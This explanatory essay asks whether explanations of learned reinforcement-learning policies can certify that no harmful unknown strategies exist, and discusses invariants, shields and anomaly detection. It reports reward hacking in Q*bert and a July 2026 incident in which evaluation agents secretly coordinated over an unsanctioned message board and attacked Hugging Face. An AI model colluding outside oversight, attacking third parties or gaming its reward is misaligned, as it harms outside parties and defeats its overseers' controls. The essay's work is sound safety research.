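# Can an explanation of a learned policy certify the absence of unknown strategies?

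## Learned policies, explanations and certificates

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, the learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase the total reward. The result is a policy, a function from what the agent observes to what it does next. In most current work, a neural network computes that function. Nobody wrote the network's rules, and nobody can simply read them off its weights.

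A learned policy is hard to vouch for because it may contain strategies that nobody foresaw and no test has triggered. One possible remedy is to explain the policy in terms a person can follow, check that the explanation is correct and complete, and search it for anything harmful. The question is whether such an explanation could serve as a certificate, which is a checkable argument that a stated property holds for every case in a stated set, under stated assumptions.

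### States, actions and rewards

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, use the standard mathematical model of the process, the Markov decision process. At each moment the environment is in some state, which consists of features such as the speed of a vehicle. The agent picks an action. A transition rule then gives the probability of each possible next state, and that probability depends only on the present state and the action. With the new state comes a reward. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones usually counting for less:

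G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A policy gives an action for every state, or a probability for each action, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. If the agent sees only part of the state, the policy has to use observations, and often a memory of earlier ones. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results when a policy runs in its environment, so it shows the policy's output along one path only.

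Consider a cart on a track of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9. It starts at cell 3, its goal is cell 9, and it must avoid cell 0. A lamp beside the track is either on or off, so there are 20 states, each consisting of a cell and a lamp setting. The reward is 1 for reaching cell 9 and -1 for entering cell 0, and either event ends the run. The lamp is off throughout training. The learned policy sends the cart right when the lamp is off and left when it is on.

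With the lamp off, the lamp-sensitive policy brings the cart to its goal in six steps. If γ is 0.9, the return is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A policy that always goes right, whether the lamp is on or off, earns the same return, so the training rewards don't favour either policy. With the lamp on from the start, the always-right policy still brings the cart to cell 9, but the lamp-sensitive policy takes it through cells 2 and 1 to cell 0, for a return of −0.81. Someone who had watched all of training might well have summed up the lamp-sensitive policy as "always go right". That description matches the policy in every state that training visited, but in only 10 of the 20 possible states.

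The cart is a toy example, but the gap is general, because the learning algorithm computes its adjustments only from situations the agent has gone through. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how two settings of a network's parameters can both do well on the training data but differ elsewhere. Which one emerges depends on the network's inductive biases (roughly, which functions it learns most readily) and on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values. Behaviour in unvisited states is therefore not arbitrary, but training never rewarded or penalised it.

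Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately produced the effect in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level, getting past the obstacles as well as before. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. However, this remedy depends on someone already suspecting that the coin's position matters, so it doesn't help with a feature that nobody thought to vary.

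An agent can also reach an unfamiliar state through its own actions, without an experimenter's intervention. Shah and colleagues built a grid game in which an agent collects apples and picks up shields against monsters. One agent trained in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. When run for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters, which left it in a situation for which its training had hardly prepared it. It kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, whereas an agent trained in 100-step episodes did not.

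### Four kinds of explanation

In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers on making policies understandable. Researchers in this field commonly distinguish local explanations, which account for one choice of action, from global ones, which describe the policy as a whole.

Attributions are local explanations that divide responsibility for a single decision among the features of the state. For an agent that takes images as input, the result is often a saliency map, which is a heat map over the image. One way to make it is to blur one patch at a time and record how much the policy's output changes. Beechey and colleagues treat the features as players in a game and use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. For each subset of features, they calculate the policy's average output when only those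 features have known values. A feature's share is the average change in this output when its value becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed.

Suppose the cart is in cell 3 with the lamp off. If the averaging treats both lamp settings as equally likely, the probability of "right" is one half before the lamp's setting is known and 1 afterward, so the lamp's share is one half and the cell's is zero. If the averaging uses only states from training, the lamp is always off and the probability is 1 from the start, so both shares are zero.

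A method closely related to attribution looks for the smallest change to the state that would change the action. For policies over discrete states, *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) finds this change by exact search. It starts from the given state, moves to neighbouring states one small change at a time, and maps the connected region in which the action stays the same. In a taxi game, a trained agent's decision to pick up a passenger held over a region of only 3 states, and one of its decisions to drive south held over 125. For the cart in cell 3 with the lamp off, the region would be the ten lamp-off states, and the nearest state with a different action would be the same cell with the lamp on. The search includes states that the agent may never reach, but it explains only one decision at a time, and only in terms of the features that the user has listed.

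Summaries by example trajectories aim at the whole policy, but show it through a few selected stretches of behaviour. The reason for selecting, according to *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), is that people cannot feasibly review what an agent does in all possible states. A well-known method, HIGHLIGHTS, runs the agent in simulation and scores each state it meets by the difference between the best and the worst action there. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives the formula:

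I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over the actions a.

The method keeps the states with the highest scores and the steps just before and after them. A viewer sees what happens where a wrong move would do a lot of harm, but only if the simulation reached those states. If the lamp were off in every simulation, every clip of the cart would show it going right. The selection can also hide differences between agents. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents of very different overall ability might produce similar summaries if they act alike in the important states.

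A surrogate policy is a second, simpler policy that imitates the original, usually after being fitted to the original's choices on a sample of states. Of the 34 surrogate methods in Saulières's survey, 17 use decision trees. Others use short programs, rules or equations. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) show a policy for driving a car up a hill that consists of three weighted sums, the largest of which determines the action. They want such policies to have "simulatability", which means that a person can work out the policy's actions by reading it. They distinguish the effort of working out one action from the effort of reading the entire policy, since finding a single action in a decision tree requires reading only one path through it. A surrogate gives an action for every state, so it is meant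 to describe the whole policy. "Always go right" is a very small surrogate for the cart's policy.

A circuit is a part of a neural network to which researchers attribute a particular behaviour. An explanation based on circuits covers the mechanism inside the network as well as its outputs. Some of the most detailed work of this kind studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found plans in the network's internal activity and showed that intervening on them affects what the agent does. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then traced in the weights how the network builds such a plan, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

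Taufeeque and colleagues class 59 of the network's 96 internal channels as carriers of the plan. When they erased what these channels carry over from one step to the next, the rate of solved puzzles fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen plan channels lowered it by 41.3%. They say they have only partially reverse-engineered the network, and 21 channels have no label.

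The range of inputs a circuit explains depends on how researchers identify the circuit. Taufeeque and colleagues say that their analysis of the weights applies to all inputs, whereas explanations of language models based on effects measured within one prompt hold only for that prompt.

### Three strengths of assurance

Assurances about a policy vary in strength as well as scope. The strongest is a proof that a property holds for every member of a stated set under stated assumptions, with steps that a second person can check. For example, the cart's policy goes right in every lamp-off state, so if the lamp stays off and every move succeeds, a cart that starts in cell 3 never enters cell 0.

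A bound on a probability allows exceptions but limits how often they occur, and it usually rests on sampling. If the cart completes 300 independent runs without failure, under the conditions it will meet in use, one can say with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1% of runs. The 1% figure does not apply if the lamp was off in all 300 runs but will sometimes be on in use. Statistical model checking, which Saulières recommends to researchers on explanation, also samples runs, and it returns confidence scores for properties specified beforehand.

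All other evidence, such as a dozen example trajectories, a convincing saliency map or the Sokoban interventions, can't be used to calculate or bound the chance that the policy will do something quite different on an untried board. Such evidence can still be good, and the Sokoban evidence is very good.

The strength of an explanation's evidence and the amount of the policy it covers vary independently. Elashkin and Grumberg's search is exact, so its result amounts to a proof, but only about one action in a region around one state. A set of trajectories from HIGHLIGHTS concerns the whole policy but proves nothing about the states it leaves out.

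### The argument for a certificate

A strategy, in what follows, is a pattern of action across many steps that tends towards some outcome. An unknown strategy is one that the policy contains and that its examiners have neither observed nor described. The argument that an explanation could rule out harmful ones has four premises:

1. The explanation is faithful: it agrees with the policy, to a stated tolerance, on a stated set of inputs.
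2. It is exhaustive: it accounts for everything the policy does on every input in that set, with no unexplained remainder.
3. Its reader can tell from it whether any harmful strategy is present.
4. The inputs and the environment under consideration include those of deployment.

Therefore the policy contains no harmful unknown strategy that deployment could bring out.

If the policy had an unknown strategy, that strategy would have to affect what the policy does on some inputs in deployment. The examiners considered those inputs (premise 4), the explanation accounts for them (premise 2) and does so correctly (premise 1), and the reader would therefore have noticed the strategy (premise 3).

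Faithfulness and exhaustiveness are easy to confuse, but the cart example shows the difference when each rule is judged over the full set of 20 states. "Always go right" covers every state but is wrong about 10 of them, so it is not faithful. "When the lamp is off, go right" is correct wherever it applies but doesn't cover the other 10 states, so it is not exhaustive. "Go right when the lamp is off and left when it is on" is both faithful and exhaustive.

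Even that last description does not mention harm. A reader can find harm in it only by knowing where cell 0 is, that nothing stops a cart on its way there from cell 3, and that entering cell 0 is bad. The third premise assumes that the reader can apply these facts about the track and about what people want from the cart.

The fourth premise concerns the conditions in which the cart will run, such as whether the lamp ever comes on, whether the track still has ten cells, and whether there is a second lamp that nobody listed. An examiner who assumed that the ten lamp-off states were the whole set would find "always go right" faithful and exhaustive over those states, and would correctly judge it harmless there. If the lamp then came on in use, only the fourth premise would have been false.

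## What counts as an unknown strategy

A strategy consists of a pattern of action, an outcome the pattern tends towards, and a condition under which the strategy is active. For the cart's run to cell 0, the condition is that the lamp is lit. "Tends" means that the outcome follows more often when the condition holds than when it doesn't. The definition does not require that anyone intended the outcome, that the training reward favoured it, or that the network represents it as a goal.

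Examiners know a strategy once they can recognise new instances of it. Someone who watched the cart roll left and blamed a loose wheel would have seen the strategy but wouldn't know it. A strategy is therefore unknown to a group of examiners at a particular time if none of them can tell its trajectories from others. They can't design a test for it, although a test designed for something else may trigger it by chance.

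A strategy may be unknown even when the harm it causes is familiar. Everyone who knows the track knows that the cart must stay out of cell 0, and can watch for that in every run. But the examiners have no reason to light the lamp. Checking all 20 states would expose the failure even if nobody suspected the lamp, but only because somebody had already listed the lamp as a feature and cell 0 as a harm.

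### Known risks and unknown unknowns

Suppose the examiners learn what the lamp does but not how often it will be on in use. They now know the risk but not its frequency, which they can estimate by counting how often the lamp is on in the places where the cart will run. If the lamp is on from start to finish in 2% of runs, the cart will fail in 2% of runs, and more counting will make the estimate more precise. Before anyone suspected the lamp, the examiners didn't know to estimate this frequency.

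Donald Rumsfeld, then US secretary of defense, made the distinction famous in 2002 when he spoke of "things we don't know we don't know". Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, applied it to classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. They imagine a firm that uses a classifier to find web pages containing hate speech, so that advertisers can avoid them. Fewer than one page in a thousand contains any. If the classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, someone checking pages at random would have to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that it passed as harmless. Those 20,000 would include about 20 hateful pages, of which it would have missed one, and about 1,000 harmless pages that it would have wrongly flagged.

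The firm has a lot to read, but it knows what it is looking for. Attenberg and colleagues also wanted to find kinds of hate speech that the classifier's builders had never considered. They mention hatred of dwarves and hatred of data miners among the rarer kinds, and note that both are real cases. A tester can search for pages that express hatred of data miners only after thinking of that category, and otherwise has to wait for one to turn up.

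They paid members of the public up to 50 cents for each page that fooled the classifier, with the most money for pages on which it was confidently wrong. For hate speech, the classifier was wrong on 27% of the submitted pages, compared with 9% in the usual check, which samples pages evenly across the classifier's levels of confidence. For adult content, the figures were over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that the public found, the classifier had rated an offensive page harmless with full confidence. The errors also seemed to form coherent groups, as one would expect if the builders had overlooked whole types of page. This is good evidence that people with fresh ideas find errors that routine sampling misses, but it doesn't show how many types of page nobody thought of.

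In this literature, an unknown unknown is a case where the model is wrong but highly confident, and a known unknown is one where it is wrong and unsure. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016), which uses these definitions, describes a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which all the dogs are black and all the cats are white or brown. The classifier may learn to use colour alone, and will then confidently label a white dog as a cat.

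An unknown strategy is one that people don't know about, but these definitions measure what is unknown by the model's confidence. Anyone who learns that the training photographs showed only black dogs can predict the classifier's mistake about white ones, yet the classifier will still make it with full confidence. Conversely, a policy may give nearly equal probabilities to two actions at every step of a strategy that nobody has noticed. Unlike photographs, the steps of a strategy also have no true labels. The cart's move from cell 3 to cell 2 does no damage in itself, and an always-right cart placed in cell 2 would be fine.

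Safety engineers who work on automated driving use a classification closer to the one needed here. ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise even though no part of the vehicle has broken, sorts driving scenarios into four groups by whether the developers know of them and whether they are dangerous. The 2019 version called the most troublesome group "unknown unsafe" scenarios. Developers are expected to discover as many of these as they can and then argue that the remaining risk is acceptably small, which is a weaker claim than that none remain. The same two questions apply to strategies, although a strategy is a pattern in what the policy does rather than a situation on the road, and the answer to one question does not determine the answer to the other.

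### Unknown to whom, and in what terms

Whether examiners can describe a strategy depends on the terms they have. If they describe the cart's situation by its cell and its lamp, they can state the lamp rule and only need to try the combination. But suppose their log records only cell numbers, and the lamp is on in one run out of ten. In the log, the cart goes right from cell 3 in nine runs and left in the tenth. The examiners may well conclude that the policy is slightly random. No rule about cells alone is correct, however many runs they record.

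Lakkaraju and colleagues make a similar point about automated searches for errors. Their program groups test items by their features and by the classifier's confidence, then samples from each group, returning more often to groups where it has found errors. This works only if errors cluster and the available features distinguish the clusters. If the features can't do that, they say, no learning algorithm will do better than blind search. Examiners who lack the relevant features will therefore have trouble even with a lot of data and a clever search method.

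Some of the best evidence about strategies that experts have no terms for comes from games, where those strategies were harmless. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program trained by reinforcement learning, played Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo won that game. *Domain-Level Explainability* (Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) discusses this move alongside the play of OpenAI Five, a system for the team video game Dota 2. A leading player who had lost to OpenAI Five said that it did things nobody had seen anyone else do, and that players now largely copied its style. So a strategy that is unknown to experts may later become ordinary to them without any change to the policy.

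Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, write H for what humans know and M for what a machine knows. They argue that most work on interpreting networks looks only at the overlap between the two. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* suggests that this overlap can be large. It reports that many human chess concepts can be accurately predicted from the internal activity of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. But this kind of test, called probing, starts from a list of human concepts, so it can't find a concept that isn't on the list.

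Schut and colleagues looked for what lies in M but outside H. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, chose different moves. For each position, they compared AlphaZero's chosen line of play with worse lines it had considered. They then searched for a direction in the network's internal activity along which the chosen line scored at least as high as the worse ones at every step, and treated each such direction as a candidate concept. They kept a candidate only if examples of it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero choose the right moves in new positions, and if AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than human games did. The first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the second removed 27.1% of the rest.

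One of their examples shows that the individual moves can be plain. Given a position with White to play, a grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it by advancing a pawn to h6, and then withdrew it to e3. The detour weakens the black king's defences by drawing the pawn forward, though it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for two lesser pieces and stand better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn were still on its original square.

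To test whether people could learn such ideas, Schut and colleagues showed four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, a set of puzzles and then AlphaZero's solutions. Before seeing any solutions, the grandmasters together found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles. Afterwards they found it in 24 of 51 new puzzles built on the same concepts. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and did worse on 2. There was no untaught group for comparison, so easier puzzles or practice in looking for odd moves may have contributed to the improvement. These limits support treating the result as only a proof of concept, which is what Schut and colleagues call it.

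They also found the concepts hard to put into words. They describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and suggest that a truly novel concept may need a new word. A grandmaster might therefore learn to recognise a strategy without being able to define it. Such a strategy is known by the definition used here, because the grandmaster can sort trajectories by hand. But nobody could yet write it as a formula for a computer to check, and a second examiner would have to rely on the grandmaster's judgement.

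This difficulty bears on the third premise of the argument for a certificate, that a reader can tell from the explanation whether any harmful strategy is present. Andrulis and colleagues point out that explanations are often meant to help people predict what a system will do, which assumes that the expert already understands the problem well enough to judge the right action. They think a simplified model of a policy is unlikely to preserve a superhuman strategy in any meaningful way. Their position paper offers no experiment, so this is an informed guess, but it is plausible for surrogates built from human features. A small decision tree limited to the usual chess features, for example, could hardly explain why the bishop goes to g5 first.

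AlphaGo's move also shows why a certificate should concern harmful strategies rather than unknown ones in general. A policy that could use only strategies its examiners had already thought of could never improve on them. Harm is easy to set aside in Go because a strange move can at worst lose the game, but there is no such limit on the harm a policy can do when it controls a vehicle.

### How strategies stay unknown

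Some strategies are unknown because they belong to states that nobody has visited. Examples are the cart's behaviour with the lamp on and the shield-collecting of Shah and colleagues' agent once it had destroyed all the monsters. For policies that take images as input, almost all possible inputs are unvisited. A common format for Atari video games feeds the network four images of 84 by 84 pixels. With 256 possible shades of grey per pixel, there are about 10^67,970 possible inputs. Most could never occur in a game, but nobody has a list of those that could.

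Other strategies have already occurred, perhaps many times, without anyone recognising them. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, came across two in the Atari game Q*bert, in which a character hops between platforms. They trained their networks with an evolution strategy, which is a training method and not a strategy in the sense used here. It makes hundreds of randomly altered copies of a network, plays the game with each, and combines the alterations that scored best. Although it differs from standard reinforcement learning, it also learns from the score and produces a policy.

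In one solution, the agent stopped trying to finish the level and waited until an enemy was right beside it. It then jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for a new one, and the agent kept repeating the cycle. This strategy is odd but easy to understand once someone has watched it.

The other solution used a bug in the game. The agent finished the first level and then hopped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The platforms then began to blink, and the agent quickly collected close to a million points without the game moving on to the second round. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say they do not know why the game does this. They ran the same network 30 times from slightly different starting conditions, and 22 of the runs ended with a low score. At that rate, someone who watched only five runs would have about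 a one in five chance of never seeing the bug.

This strategy was unknown before anyone looked, even though the training method had presumably been rewarding it for some time. It became known once the researchers could describe what it looked like. They could then have written a simple test for it, such as flagging any run in which the score passes half a million before the second round. They could also estimate its frequency, at 8 runs in 30, or about 27% under those starting conditions. They still couldn't explain the mechanism or say which starting conditions triggered it, but a strategy can be known, in the sense used here, without that information.

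Whether the exploit was harmful depends on what the game was for. The exploit did very well on the score, which was all that the training method used, but someone who wanted an agent that completes levels would call it a failure.

Other strategies appear only against a particular opponent, or when several agents act together. Suppose a person switches the cart's lamp on whenever the cart is in cell 4 and off whenever it is in cell 3. The cart starts in cell 3 with the lamp off and goes right. In cell 4 the lamp is on, so the cart goes left, and it keeps shuttling between the two cells for as long as the person likes. The examiners could have checked the action in all 20 states, including the two that make up the shuttling, and watched complete runs with the lamp steadily on and steadily off, without ever seeing the cart shuttle.

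A real case on a much larger scale occurred in July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which AI agents worked on separate tasks and were supposed to have no contact with one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an inquiry led by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack the company Hugging Face. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected to find a few separate breakouts or some arrangement built into the evaluation, and that none of the communication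 was expected or allowed. Cheating by a single agent was a known risk with public examples, but she had not anticipated cooperation on this scale, and examining one properly isolated agent could not have revealed it.

### Whether a weakness counts as a strategy

An opponent may also find a way to make a policy fail. The Go program KataGo beats the best human players but loses to a particular encircling plan. One could say that the strategy is entirely the opponent's, because in ordinary speech a strategy is something a player pursues, and players don't pursue defeat. Counting every failure as a strategy would also make the word too broad to be of much use.

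The cart example suggests a different answer. When a short circuit turns the lamp on, the cart's run to cell 0 is a strategy by the definition at the start of this section. If a saboteur turns the lamp on instead, the policy is the same function, receives the same observations, and produces the same trajectory. It would be strange for the saboteur's motives to determine whether the policy contains the strategy. An examiner who wants to know whether the cart is safe also needs to know about both cases.

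From here on, an exploitable weakness counts as a strategy of the policy if the policy's own actions over many steps form a pattern that tends towards the bad outcome when others behave in a certain way, and if the outcome depends on those actions. The opponent's plan is still the opponent's strategy. The classifier's mistake about a white dog doesn't qualify, since it is a single decision. A vandal picking up the cart and dropping it in cell 0 doesn't qualify either, because a cart that always moves right would end up there too.

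This usage makes a certificate harder to obtain because the fourth premise then requires the examiners to consider what other agents might do, including when and in what order they act. For example, a certificate based on a steady lamp does not cover a lamp that someone can switch on and off.

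## Proving the absence of a strategy nobody has described

The third premise of the argument for a certificate is that someone who reads the explanation can tell whether any harmful strategy is present. Examiners know what to look for if they can describe the strategy. For instance, to show that the cart never doubles back near the end of its track, they can write "once the cart has been in cell 6, it never enters cell 5" and check that sentence against every run the policy can produce. Such a sentence, made precise enough for a computer to check, is a specification. A proof about a policy needs a specification because the specification is the statement to be proved.

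Nobody can state the absence of an unknown strategy in a form that a program can check. "The policy contains no harmful strategy that we have overlooked" doesn't specify what the program should look for. Searching for every possible pattern of action doesn't help either, since every policy follows some pattern. Even the cart that always moves right has a strategy of going to cell 9. The examiners have to define what would make a pattern harmful, because even a faithful and exhaustive table of the cart's 20 actions doesn't specify this.

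Auditors may be able to prove something useful about a policy without describing the unknown strategy. They can specify the outcomes they want to exclude, specify everything the policy is allowed to do, or try to detect behaviour that comes from an unfamiliar mechanism.

### Specifying outcomes instead of strategies

A harmful strategy tends towards a harmful outcome, so examiners who can describe the outcome may not need to describe the strategy. They mark certain states as bad and look for a set of states that meets three conditions:

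1. The set contains every state in which a run can start.
2. The set contains no bad state.
3. No step leaves the set. From any state in it, the policy's action and any response the environment can make lead to another state in it.

If such a set exists, no run ever reaches a bad state. Every run begins inside the set, because the set contains all the start states, and no step leaves it. By induction, every run stays inside forever, and none of the states there is bad. Computer scientists call such a set an invariant. The proof covers every strategy without having to describe any, because even a long or strange strategy consists of single steps, and no step leaves the set.

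When the lamp is off, cells 3 to 9 form an invariant for the cart. The cart starts in cell 3, and cell 0 is outside the set. The policy moves the cart one cell to the right from each of cells 3 to 8, and the run ends at cell 9, so there are only six moves to check. The cart therefore never enters cell 0 as long as the lamp stays off and every move succeeds.

Now suppose that the lamp can change at any step. The cart moves right from cell 3 to cell 4, and the lamp comes on. The policy sends the cart back to cell 3 and, if the lamp stays on, continues through cells 2 and 1 to cell 0. Any set that contains the start state and that no step leaves must contain all of these states, including the bad one, so no invariant exists. An examiner who attempted the proof would discover the lamp strategy without having suspected it, as long as they had listed the lamp as part of the state and allowed it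 to change.

Outcome specifications can therefore exclude strategies that nobody foresaw. In the OpenAI evaluation of July 2026, for example, agents jointly attacked Hugging Face, which surprised Cotra. A proof that the agents could not send each other messages would have ruled out that joint attack.

Finding an invariant for a policy computed by a large neural network is much harder than finding one for the cart. Engineers can avoid part of the difficulty by restricting what the policy may do. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a "shield", a program that lists the agent's permitted actions at each step and blocks the rest. From a model of the environment, they calculate the probability that each action in each state will lead to a violation within a fixed number of steps if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield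 blocks actions whose risk is above a chosen threshold. In one of their examples, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. If the vehicle keeps its speed, it will be at position 5 after one step, and from there even braking leads to a collision within two more steps. The shield therefore permits only braking.

A shield for the cart would need to block only one action, going left from cell 1. Cells 1 to 9, with the lamp on or off, then form an invariant under any policy, so people can know that the shielded cart stays out of cell 0 without understanding the learned policy. They do need to understand the shield, which for realistic problems is usually a huge table. Rieder and colleagues explain shields with decision trees several orders of magnitude smaller than the table.

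### What an outcome specification misses

If the lamp stays on, the shielded cart goes left to cell 1, has to go right to cell 2, and then moves back and forth between the two forever. It never enters cell 0, but it also never reaches its goal. A policy that could also stand still might stop at cell 5 forever. If the track runs along a hospital corridor, the cart blocks the corridor even though the proof that it never enters cell 0 is still correct.

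The examiners can add a requirement that the cart eventually reaches cell 9. An invariant can't prove this, because a cart that stands still never leaves the set. The examiners can instead use a quantity that falls at every step and can't fall forever. With the lamp off, the distance to cell 9 starts at six and falls by one with each move, so the cart arrives after six moves. A cart that stops at cell 5 fails this test because its distance stops falling.

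But someone had to think of the blocked corridor first. The improved specification still doesn't cover a person standing in cell 7, and the examiners couldn't express a collision with that person, since a state consists only of a cell and a lamp setting. When examiners specify outcomes, they no longer have to foresee every strategy that leads to a harm, only the harm itself, but the proof doesn't rule out harms they leave out. That is often a good tradeoff. There may be countless ways for a cart to end up in cell 0, but they share one outcome, and people usually know more about what they want to avoid than about how a network might bring it about.

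### Listing everything the policy may do

Examiners could list all permitted behaviour, rather than forbidden behaviour, and prove that the policy does nothing else. This would exclude even harms that nobody had thought of, provided that nothing on the list is harmful.

Proving the absence of a strategy nobody has described is feasible for a lift controller. Leaving aside the call buttons, a lift that serves ten floors has 60 combinations of floor, door position (open or closed) and motor setting (up, down or stopped). The rule that the motor must be stopped while the doors are open excludes 20 of them. Further rules can require that the doors open only when the lift is level with a floor, that the lift moves only towards a floor where someone has called it, and that it answers every call within a certain number of stops. The buttons greatly increase the number of states, but the same few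 rules cover them all. Because engineers built the lift, they also know that the controller can affect the world only through the motor and the doors. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes writing safety specifications as routine in the automated design of controllers, and gives collision avoidance in robotics as an example.

Even under these rules, a learned policy could always leave the second floor until last if the lift may answer calls in any order that respects the limit. The examiners could prevent this by prescribing the order, but if they prescribe every action, the policy has nothing left to learn. Looser rules allow useful surprises like those AlphaGo produced, but also harmful ones.

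For an open-ended assistant, the list itself is hard to write. An assistant acts mainly by producing text, and whether a text does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Formalising this would require a very detailed model of the world, because advice can turn out badly for many reasons. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to extract a network's beliefs. "Harm" also has disputed borderline cases. A list of safe sentences would have the same problem, since the same instructions for mixing two chemicals might help both a teacher and a poisoner.

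A sequence of individually harmless actions can also be harmful. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay discussed below, describes a program that sends ordinary requests to a database server on the internet. One particular sequence of these requests triggers a bug in the server that nobody has found. The commenter thinks programmers could well prove that their own software does what they want, even under attack. To prove that it will never damage anyone else's software, they would have to include in the proof every way the rest of the world might break. The lift avoids this difficulty because engineers know everything it is connected to.

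### Detecting an unfamiliar mechanism

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical AI safety research organisation, has proposed examining how a system produces its behaviour, so that nobody needs to know in advance what bad behaviour looks like. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces the idea with a machine-learning system that predicts what the cameras in a diamond vault will show over the next hour. The cameras will show a diamond if it stays where it is, and also if a thief tampers with them. The prediction looks the same in both cases, but different mechanisms inside the system might produce it.

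To build a detector, researchers would find an explanation of how the network produces its outputs in situations where people trust its behaviour. For each new input, the detector would check whether that explanation still accounts for the output, and raise an alarm if it doesn't. *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, 2024) describes the aim as flagging outputs that a system produces for "unusual reasons", and adds that people don't have to understand the mechanism. For the cart, the explanation would cover why it goes right during training. When the lamp came on and another part of the network took over, the detector would raise an alarm at the first move to the left, even if nobody knew where the cart was heading.

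Unfamiliar mechanisms aren't always harmful. A detector trained on ordinary chess might well have flagged AlphaZero's bishop move. An alarm during use also comes too late to count as a certificate. To certify the policy, the examiners would have to prove beforehand that no input in deployment can set off the detector. Such a proof would be very valuable because they could specify it without describing any strategy or harm, but they would have to define "the same mechanism", which nobody has done satisfactorily. If the explanation is merely that the network multiplies its inputs by its weights, it covers every output and the detector never raises an alarm. If it lists exactly which neurons are active and how strongly, almost every new input is an anomaly.

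*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which ARC published in June 2026, says that nobody has turned the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture", let alone provided serious evidence for it. Its author, who says he doesn't speak for all of ARC, can't say how the idea would work and doubts that anyone else there can, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it studies why models perform well. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, by a former ARC researcher, makes the related point that what counts as explaining a model's behaviour well enough is always a little fuzzy.

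*MAD Agenda*, an undated research plan on a personal website, tries to make the idea precise with mathematical conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress. It still treats defining the problems as unfinished work, which is consistent with ARC's assessment.

ARC's main plan now relies on mechanistic estimates of how often a model will fail catastrophically, and it still requires a specification. According to the June article, the plan needs a well-defined function that scores a model's outputs, or the resulting states of the world, as good or bad. Its author considers this the most neglected part of the agenda.

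### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues have made the most ambitious proposal for proving things about outcomes. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it does, provided the world behaves as the model describes. The invariant argument for the cart is a small example of this approach. Its world model contains the rules for how the cart moves and how the lamp behaves, its specification forbids cell 0, and its verifier checks the three conditions.

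Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. World models range from none at all, through a trained black-box simulator, to models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete account of everything people want. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, and they count only the top three levels as giving strong guarantees. At level 8, the verifier tests the system and can state how much of the state space it has not yet covered. At level 9, it gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure, and at level 10 a person can also read and check the proof.

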